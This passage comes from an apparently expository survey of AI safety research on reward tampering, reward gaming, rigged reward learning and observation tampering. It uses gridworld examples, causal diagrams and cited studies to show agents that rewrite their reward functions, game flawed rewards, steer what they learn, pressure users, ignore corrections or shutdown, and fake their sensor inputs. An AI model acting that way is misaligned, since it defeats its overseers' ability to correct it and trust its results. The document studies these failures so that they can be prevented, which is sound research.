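A nested counterfactual shows how much of this comes from tampering. If the diamond and rocks were in the same places but the parameters had kept their initial values, the agent would receive $2 - 1 = 1$ point per step. The other 2 points come from its effect on the reward function.

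Starting with the correct function would not solve the problem. An agent that earned +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks would still gain by flipping the rock parameter to +1, because the two rocks would then add to its reward.

### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect reward without doing its task by exploiting a mistake in the reward function rather than changing the function. Everitt and colleagues call this reward gaming. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Without altering the program that counted its points, it learned to score more by going in a small circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly and crashing into other boats.

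Designers can fix some cases of gaming by rewriting the reward formula. A lift controller rewarded for short waiting times may pick people up and never let them out, and counting travel time too fixes that fault. Rewriting the formula does not prevent tampering, because the agent can replace the new formula too. Adding a penalty for tampering doesn't work for a standard agent either, because by the time the penalty is due, the agent's replacement formula is computing the reward, and it may omit the penalty.

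Whether an act counts as tampering or gaming depends on which part of the world the designers label "the reward function". In the gridworld, for example, we can treat the two parameters as part of the state, $S'_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$, and define a fixed reward function $R'(S'_t) = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The agent has the same moves, rewards and optimal policy as before. But the parameter tiles are now ordinary switches, and the reward function is a badly written one that gives reward for rocks when a switch is in the wrong position. The behavior that counted as tampering under the old description therefore counts as gaming under the new one. Everitt and colleagues accept that a standard MDP does not determine which description is right.

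The choice of what to label as the reward function still matters in practice, because the remedies for tampering hold the labelled part fixed when the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose a reward program looks up the value of each object in a separate price file. If the designer labels only the program as the reward function, the file remains part of the state, and the agent still has a reason to edit it. Labelling too much is also a mistake. If the designer also labelled the number of diamonds in the goal area as part of the reward function, that number would be held fixed too, and the agent would have no reason to move a diamond.

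### Judging the future by today's function

Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences against tampering, such as isolating or encrypting the reward function. They therefore look for agents that have no reason to tamper with it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, while designing what he called a Gödel machine. This is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. To keep it from simply rewriting its goal, he had the machine judge possible futures by the reward function in force when it makes its choice. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, a standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximise the expected values of these sums, where $m$ is the last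 time step:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The only difference is that $\Theta_k$ replaces $\Theta_t$. To choose an action, the current-reward-function agent predicts the states that each available plan would lead to, scores them all with $\Theta_k$, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step it does the same with $\Theta_{k+1}$, which may differ from $\Theta_k$. The agent cannot tamper with $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when it chooses $A_k$. It can change later parameters, but they do not appear in the sum.

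The sum also excludes future reward signals. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward, raises it far beyond its normal range, and then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower the value again. A current-reward-function agent could predict all of this, but it would score the predicted future by applying today's function to the state of the computers, so a large number in memory would add nothing to the score.

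To work this way, an agent must predict states separately from rewards. Many successful reinforcement learning systems are "model-free", meaning they learn how much reward to expect from an action without learning an explicit model of what will happen. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter saw no way to apply the principle to such systems. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have since built an approximation for them in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, though it needs some initial data free of reward hacking and uses a model of the environment to compare possible futures.

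Current-reward-function optimisation also does not prevent gaming. If today's function rewards a boat for driving in circles, the agent will judge plans by that function and drive in circles. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method and give CoastRunners as an example.

### Time-inconsistency

Because the agent looks up its reward function again at every step, it can work against its own earlier choices. In the gridworld, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the function then changes to reward diamonds, the agent will push the same rocks out to make room.

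This behaviour is time-inconsistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies the problem in agents that give less weight to rewards further in the future. Under some common ways of setting these weights, an agent will make a plan and later abandon it. A current-reward-function agent instead abandons its plan because its reward function changes.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how they plan for possible changes to their reward function. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that a different reward function may guide its later actions. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will always guide its actions.

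To model the TI-considering agent, they treat each time step as a separate agent with its own rewards. The diagram then contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1$ is the reward at time 3 as judged by the agent at time 1. The parameter $\Theta_2$ does not affect this judgement directly, but it does affect what the agent does at time 2. If the agent at time 1 wants rocks in the goal area, it has a reason to make sure that the agent at time 2 wants them too.

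The TI-considering agent finds its policy by working backwards. It first finds the best action at the final decision for every possible state and reward function. Knowing what it would do later in each case, it then finds the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals for this reason. Bill Hibbard proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showing that an agent of this kind has an optimal policy that never modifies its utility function. Other optimal policies might still modify it, but Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. This result is more useful for safety because a designer wants to know that the agent will not tamper, not merely that it can act optimally without tampering.

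The agent only needs to preserve the function enough that its later actions are optimal by the current one. It would have no reason to prevent a change that doubled all rewards, for example, because the same actions would still be optimal.

The TI-ignoring agent comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. It considers each policy, predicts the states that would follow if it kept to that policy until the end, and scores them with the current reward function, so it does not need to predict future reward functions. In the diagram of what the agent is optimising, no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, so the agent has no reason to protect or change the reward function.

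Everitt and Hutter express the difference in terms of interventions. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's policy at time $t$. The TI-considering agent evaluates $do(\pi_t = \pi)$, which sets its policy now and allows later changes. The TI-ignoring agent evaluates $do(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)$, which sets its policy at every step from now on, even though the policy may in fact change.

Planning for changes to the reward function does not by itself prevent tampering. A standard agent can foresee every change and still have no reason to prevent it, because its later actions will continue to maximise whatever reward it receives. An agent has a reason to preserve the function only if it also evaluates the future by $\Theta_k$.

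### What the three agents do in the gridworld

An example with invented numbers shows why the agents behave differently. Suppose an agent that takes the direct route across the user's tile can get the objects it wants into the goal area with 12 steps left. Going round the user uses 2 of those steps, and going round the user and also stepping on the diamond parameter's tile uses 3. The table gives each agent's score for the three plans, as judged at the start, and what the agent then does.

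| Agent | Across the user | Round the user | Round the user, over the diamond tile | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 20 | 27 | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | −12 | 20 | 9 | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | 24 | 20 | 18 | Meets the user on its way and gathers diamonds |

The standard agent counts whatever reward it will receive. It can get 1 point per step for the diamond after a correction, 2 for the rocks if it avoids the user, or 3 for everything if it tampers. Tampering is worth $3 \times 9 = 27$ points.

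The TI-considering agent judges everything by the initial function. If it crosses the user's tile, it will later bring in the diamond, which the initial function scores at −1 for each of 12 steps. If it changes the diamond parameter, it will bring in both the diamond and the rocks, for a score of $(2 - 1) \times 9 = 9$. It scores highest if it does neither and gathers rocks.

The TI-ignoring agent also uses the initial function, but assumes it will keep gathering rocks whichever way it goes. The direct route is the quickest, so the agent expects $2 \times 12 = 24$ points from taking it. It doesn't earn them, because the user corrects the function on the way and the agent then gathers the diamond.

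Under the intended reward function, the standard agent scores −9, the TI-considering agent −20 and the TI-ignoring agent 12. The agent that preserves its reward function does worse here than the one that tampers with it, because the function it preserves is wrong.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly by luck. It reaches the user only because the user is on its way. If reaching the user required a detour, the agent would have no reason to take it and would gather rocks until the end.

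### Which agent to prefer

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer would prefer the TI-considering agent if the initial function is right and a fault might corrupt it, and the TI-ignoring agent if the initial function is probably wrong and the user is reliable.

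Everitt and his coauthors have changed their emphasis over time. The 2016 paper concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The TI-ignoring agent is faulty by that standard. The 2018 report also treats indifference to such changes as a failure, and warns that an agent with a corrupted goal may do far more damage than one with a broken sensor. The later paper presents the same indifference as an advantage when users need to make corrections. That view seems more realistic for present systems, whose designers often find mistakes in their reward functions after training has begun.

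Ignoring future changes to the reward function has a drawback even when the user is reliable. Suppose the agent can start an unstoppable process for making diamonds, and the user will later decide not to reward diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent will start the process anyway, because the current reward function rewards diamonds. Agents that learn the intended reward function from the user can account for possible corrections in advance.

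A designer may also end up with one type of agent without choosing it. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, estimates an action's value from the actions the agent actually takes afterwards. Q-learning instead assumes the agent will take the best actions afterwards. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may therefore be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

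### Three assumptions

The results for both agents depend on certain arrows being absent from their diagrams. The 2016 paper combines these conditions under the name "modification independence" and describes the part about the agent's beliefs as mainly technical. The later paper separates them into three assumptions and argues that they point to real ways the designs can fail.

Both agents rely on the assumption that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Formally, there is no arrow from any $\Theta_t$ to a state. The assumption fails when others can inspect the agent's reward function and respond to what they find. For example, a trading agent might get better terms if its partners could see that it values keeping agreements. It would then have a reason to change its reward function to persuade them. It would still have this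 reason if it ignored the effect on its own later actions, because the change would affect reward through the partners' behaviour.

The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Once the agent knows the current state and action, the history of reward functions must not help it predict the next state:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

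The diagram has no arrow from the intended function $\Theta_*$ to the states, which assumes that the intended function does not influence them. This assumption fails whenever users act on their own preferences. If a household robot learns from a correction that its owner likes the windows open, it also learns that the owner will probably open them. A TI-considering agent might therefore alter its reward function just to see how the owner reacts. The TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions.

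This assumption probably fails in most homes and offices. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2019 that one can infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings, because people have already arranged them to suit themselves.

Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*. When the agent uses today's function to score a future time step, the score must depend only on the state at that time and not on the reward function then in force. Both agents need this assumption, and well-meaning designers could easily break it by adding a penalty to today's function for any future in which the reward function has changed. Unlike in the standard agent, the penalty would count, because today's function does all the scoring. But unless it distinguishes tampering from correction, it also gives the TI-ignoring agent a reason to avoid the user. The 2016 paper points out that such penalties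 can also discourage useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code run faster.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will often hold only partly, and recommend judging case by case how much the violations matter. The diagrams help by showing which arrow each violation adds and whether it creates a new path to reward.

### When the intended function can change too

The model also assumes that the intended function $\Theta_*$ stays fixed, which makes it possible to call a correction right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the changing parameter is a person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs, and the machine can influence it.

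In one example, Bob initially scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but scores it at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him if it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. This objective is like the standard agent's, with Bob's preferences in place of the reward function.

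Scoring every moment by Bob's initial preferences removes the gain from converting him, just as holding $\Theta_k$ fixed removes the gain from tampering. But Carroll and colleagues show that this can cause "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed at the start, even if he would have come to question them. A TI-ignoring agent that looked up the client's preferences again at each step would follow him when he changed his mind, but it would have no reason to help him change it. The mathematics does not determine whether the agent should help.

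## Learning a reward function without steering what is learned

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections to its reward function but never seeks or plans for them, whereas an agent that learns its reward function from people has a reason to do both.

An agent that learns its reward function while acting can affect what it learns through its actions. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and Hutter, a robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question whose obvious answer is "paper clips". In another, a system that governs a city according to residents' online feedback discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and soon approves all of its own actions.

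### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this kind of steering. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal. The child gets 10 points after adopting the banker reward function $R_B$ and 1 after adopting the doctor reward function $R_D$.

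In general, let $h_n$ be the complete history of an agent's $n$ actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ of each reward function after each history. The agent also has a prior $\xi$, which gives the probability of each environment $\mu$ it might be in. Here an environment specifies what each parent would say. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

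$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The policy affects which histories occur, and the history determines which reward function does the scoring. An agent can therefore raise $V$ by making an easier reward function more likely.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it consists of learning facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every $R$ and $h_n$

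$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment. The causal graph has no directed path from the policy to the reward function.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho) R$ be the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any earlier history $h_m$, the expected value

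$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. The probability-weighted average of the agent's possible future beliefs about the environment equals its present belief, whatever policy it follows. The expected reward function is therefore $\sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)\, e_\eta(\mu)$, where $e_\eta(\mu)$ is the average reward function in environment $\mu$, and this does not depend on the policy $\pi$. Everitt and Hutter make the same point about any agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such an agent cannot plan to push its beliefs towards a conclusion it prefers, because evidence it already knew it would receive would not change them.

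Whether a learning process meets either condition depends on the prior. The child always follows the same rule, but the result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's belief | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Uninfluenceable |
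| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Banker or doctor, ½ each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, but the outcome may differ. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the answers revealed a fact about the environment, $R_B$ would have to be right in this environment, because the mother's answer makes the child certain of it. By the same reasoning, the father's answer would make $R_D$ right in this environment. $R_B$ and $R_D$ cannot both be right, so no rule $\eta$ exists.

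### Why unriggable learning can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the danger of the middle case with a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions, so that it earns reward if the other side wins. The probability that it will be rewarded for white winning is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and deliberately loses.

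Unriggable learning is equivalent to uninfluenceable learning only if the set of possible environments is large enough. By the theorem, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that makes the same predictions about observations and has the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. For example, when the parents' answers are independent coin tosses, the new process uses the reward function $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ if both parents would say banker, $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ if both would say doctor, and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average reward function is $R_B$, as before.

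The two processes also lead to the same optimal behaviour. The theorem therefore applies to the chess player too, so some uninfluenceable process with odd reward functions would also lead an agent to lose its games on purpose. Uninfluenceability rules out steering, but the designer still has to choose a rule $\eta$ that identifies the right reward function.

### An action that is worse by every standard

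Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. For example, the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" might still ask the mother, even if asking her loses 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Function the child adopts | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
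| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward with certainty in this way. They also show that, for any riggable process, one can make the optimal agent do so by replacing the candidate reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning process.

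They also trained agents on a small grid version of the example. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 under $R_B$. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 under $R_D$. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody stays evenly divided between the two reward functions. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received if it had walked straight to the mother, whose answer they treated as correct. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up.

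| What the agent believes | Standard agent | True score | Counterfactual agent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
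| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The third row is weak evidence for the counterfactual design, because the experimenters chose to judge the agents by the mother's answer, which is what the counterfactual agent aims at. The second row does not depend on that choice, because both parents would say doctor. The standard agent's model predicts this answer, but the agent expects 4.9 points if it never asks, so it stays away from them.

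### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse two ways of making learning uninfluenceable. In *direct learning*, the intended reward parameter $\Theta_*$ is a hidden node with arrows into every reward and into the nodes $D_2, D_3, \ldots$, which represent data from the user, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections. The agent observes these data before its later decisions. The diagram has no implemented reward function. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In CIRL, a machine tries to achieve a person's goal while inferring it from what the person does.

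No arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot change it. It can affect the data, but data reach the rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, as on the path

$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent's only reason to influence $D_2$ is therefore to make it a better guide to $\Theta_*$. This requires the three assumptions from the analysis of reward function tampering, with user data in place of the implemented reward function. The data must affect the world only through the agent's actions, the intended function must not affect the states, and the rewards must not depend on the data.

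To score a plan, a direct learner simulates the states and data that would follow, works out what it would believe about $\Theta_*$ after seeing all of them, and scores the simulated states by that belief. Everitt and colleagues warn that scoring the states by the agent's present best guess about $\Theta_*$ would turn it into a TI-ignoring agent. The agent must also interpret the simulated data with its current learning rule, because otherwise it could gain by replacing the rule.

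In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible. As an invented example, suppose again that the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, but that reaching the user now takes a detour, which leaves 10 steps of reward instead of 12. The agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. These two reward functions are negatives of each other, so without a visit every plan has an expected score of 0. After a visit, the agent earns 10 points for the diamond or 20 for the rocks, an average of 15. It therefore makes the detour, which a TI-ignoring agent would not do. It gains nothing by stepping on the parameter tiles, because it can't learn what the user wants from a change it made itself.

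This protection comes from scoring plans by $\Theta_*$, and uncertainty about the world is not enough to provide it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if rewiring guarantees more reward than any genuine outcome, an agent maximising expected reward will rewire its reward whenever it can, whatever it believes. In the proof, the rewired signal counts as reward. A direct learner would instead score the same future by the intended function, which gives the rewired signal no value.

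### The counterfactual design

In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises the implemented reward function as it would have been if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it has to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. But if the goal is what would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note does not help, because the note is not evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

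Any learning process $\rho$ can be made uninfluenceable in this way. The designer chooses a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ without optimising it for reward. For each environment, the new rule considers the histories that this policy would produce and the reward functions that $\rho$ would learn from them:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

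Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most nodes. In one copy, the agent chooses the actions, which lead to the actual states $S_t$ and implemented reward functions $\Theta_t$. In the other, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ chooses the actions, which lead to hypothetical states $\tilde S_t$ and reward functions $\tilde\Theta_t$. Both copies share the same $\Theta_*$, so the user has the same intentions in each. The reward combines the actual state with the hypothetical reward function:

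$$R_t = R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t).$$

No directed path leads from the agent's actions to $\tilde\Theta_t$. The actual reward function is still useful evidence, because the user's real corrections help the agent predict the hypothetical ones. As in direct learning, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative.

Suppose $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ goes to the user and stays there in the rocks-and-diamonds world. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without needing to visit the user first.

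### The incentive to seek information

Both designs leave the agent a reason to seek information, so Everitt and colleagues make a weaker claim for them than for the TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to influence its reward function. Wanting to know more about the task is usually good, but they note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

Return to the detour example. Suppose that a polite question gets the right answer 80% of the time, and that relentless questioning always does. The polite question is then worth

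$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \cdot 20 - 0.2 \cdot 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \cdot 10 - 0.2 \cdot 10) = 9$$

points on average, while certainty is worth 15. Each extra step spent on questioning costs 1.5 points, so the agent gains by pressing the user for up to three more steps and breaks even at four. Nothing in its learning process discourages this. It would stop sooner only if some of the reward functions it considers possible penalised harassing the user.

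In assistance games, which generalise CIRL, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that the machine can have reasons to restrict what the person sees, even though this destroys useful information. For example, it may do so to communicate its private information. In the paper's experiments, the incentive to restrict observations grew with the amount of private information the machine had.

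Another incentive to interfere arises if the person considers only the immediate reward of each decision. It disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the machine their preferences through a separate channel. The machine may also hide information from someone who makes more mistakes when given all the facts, and a channel for preferences does not remove that incentive. The machine does not need to change the person's preferences in any of these cases, so uninfluenceable learning would not prevent the interference.

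### Assumptions that data cannot correct

A direct learner also needs a likelihood, $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$, that describes how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the intended rewards, so it cannot learn this relationship from data, and the designer has to specify it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this assumption does not describe data that the agent has corrupted. Suppose the agent accidentally changes a user's message from "diamonds" to "rocks". If the likelihood allows for such accidents, the agent will give the message little weight. If the likelihood attributes every message to a roughly rational user, the agent will take the message as strong evidence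 that the user wants rocks.

The problem is worse if the reward predictor, the part of the system that learns about rewards, discounts unreliable data less than the part that predicts the world. The agent can then foresee that false data will mislead the reward predictor, and plan to supply it. Everitt and Hutter discuss a test that would reject such plans by allowing a policy only if the reward predictor's expected future belief equals its present belief for every candidate reward function. This enforces unriggability while the agent searches for a policy. But if the agent can already predict what the reward predictor will learn from honest users, every policy may fail the test.

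They also recommend using data about situations other than the current one, so that the system can cross-check the data. An agent that receives only reward signals cannot tell a corrupted signal from one that reflects real success.

The counterfactual design doesn't require a specified likelihood, because the agent can observe how users change the implemented reward function and learn to predict what they would do under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. This works only if users respond to events in the same stable way in both copies of the diagram. Both designs can also need a lot of computation.

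### Ignoring genuine corrections

A direct learner will ignore a correction that it considers uninformative. This is useful if the user has made a mistake, but harmful if the likelihood is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in the candidate reward functions remove the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent may also override people it expects to choose badly.

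A counterfactual agent will ignore a correction that the user would not have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Suppose that an agent following this policy would stand beside the user all day, while the real agent does useful work and breaks something the user never thought to mention. The user's complaint changes the actual reward function but not the hypothetical one. Everitt and Hutter add that such an agent cannot ask for particular information, so it learns what it needs only if the fixed policy would have reached situations where users reveal it. A more exploratory policy would help, but it would also influence users more, which $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is meant to avoid.

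Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that combines uninfluenceable learning with being TI-ignoring about the learning process. The agent plans for what it will learn under its current learning rule but assumes that the rule will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing the rule. If learning goes wrong, the user can install a rule that always outputs the current implemented reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

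The proposal partly addresses a limitation that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. They expect any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" or a "parent". The combined design lets people make changes later because the agent ignores those changes when it plans. It still depends on the user noticing a fault before the agent does something irreversible, and the agent has no reason to help the user find one.

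### Preferences that the agent can change

Both designs assume a fixed intended reward function. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption through the example of Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to disregard that instruction. A direct learner would have to treat both instructions as evidence about one unchanging goal. If the assistant changed Alice's mind by soothing her worries about her health, the diagram needs an arrow from its actions to $\Theta_*$, and the argument for uninfluenceability fails.

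Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best action in many settings is to do nothing. They also show that influence in the same mathematical example can seem objectionable or desirable, depending on the accompanying story, so the diagram alone may not determine which version of Alice the assistant should serve.

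More recent work on assistance games has not removed this difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but assumes that the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the machine cannot influence them.

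## Tampering with the observations behind the reward

Uninfluenceable learning can give an agent the right reward function, but that function still computes rewards from the agent's sensor data. An agent can feed the function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination. Once the car finds the bug, it stops driving. They call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function.

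Judging the future by today's reward function does not prevent observation tampering. That function takes the GPS reading as input, so it assigns full reward to a future in which the receiver falsely reports an arrival.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau describe the problem in general terms. They place a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. All observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it with any function $d: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{O}$ that turns one observation into another.

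An agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the box being real, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if the box is real but it doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1 - p)$, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

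$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become sure enough by exploring.

They consider three other agents. The first seeks a goal defined by its observations, and programs the box to show that goal being reached. The second is rewarded for predicting its observations, and makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because the box's output teaches it nothing about its surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this exception to cases where the agent cannot predict its environment and the box cannot produce truly random observations. Otherwise the box might surprise the agent as much as the world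 does.

### Taping diamonds to the lens

To draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, Everitt and colleagues separate the state $S_t$ from the observation $O_t$:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t).$$

The parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how features of the world that matter to the task appear in the observation. The agent can change this parameter, which creates the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

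Some changes to $\Theta^O_t$ are harmless. For example, if the agent turns its head, the same diamond appears in a different part of the picture. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship outside the range the designers intended.

They also define the relationship in terms of features that matter to the task, because a definition in terms of the whole state would miss obvious cases. A camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, but the relationship between the camera's image and the diamonds has changed.

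In the gridworld version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

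The grid contains one real diamond, so the honest plan earns 1 point per step and the tampering plan earns 4. If the honest plan leaves 12 steps to collect reward and tampering takes 8 steps longer, tampering leaves 4 steps and earns 16 points instead of 12. If the agent had walked to the same place with a clear lens, it would have seen no diamonds and earned nothing. The whole reward depends on the agent's effect on $\Theta^O$, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta^O$.

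Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a kind of reward gaming, but gaming does not always involve false inputs. In CoastRunners, for example, the game correctly registered every target the boat hit.

### Shared and separate sensors

If the agent and the reward function use the same camera, tampering with it also leaves the agent with less information. The diagram shows this drawback as a path from the observation $O_t$ through the agent's next action to later rewards.

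For example, suppose the agent does not know where the goal area is, and can tape fakes to the lens only before it starts looking. With its view covered, it finds the area one time in five, so four fake diamonds earn an average of 0.8 points per step, less than the 1 point for a real diamond. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tape the fakes to that camera and keep its own view clear. It then finds the goal area every time and collects 4 points per step.

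Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is in this position even though it has a single stream of observations. Its reward is a separate part of each observation, so it can overwrite the reward without changing the rest. The agents that seek goals or predictable observations have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see their environment.

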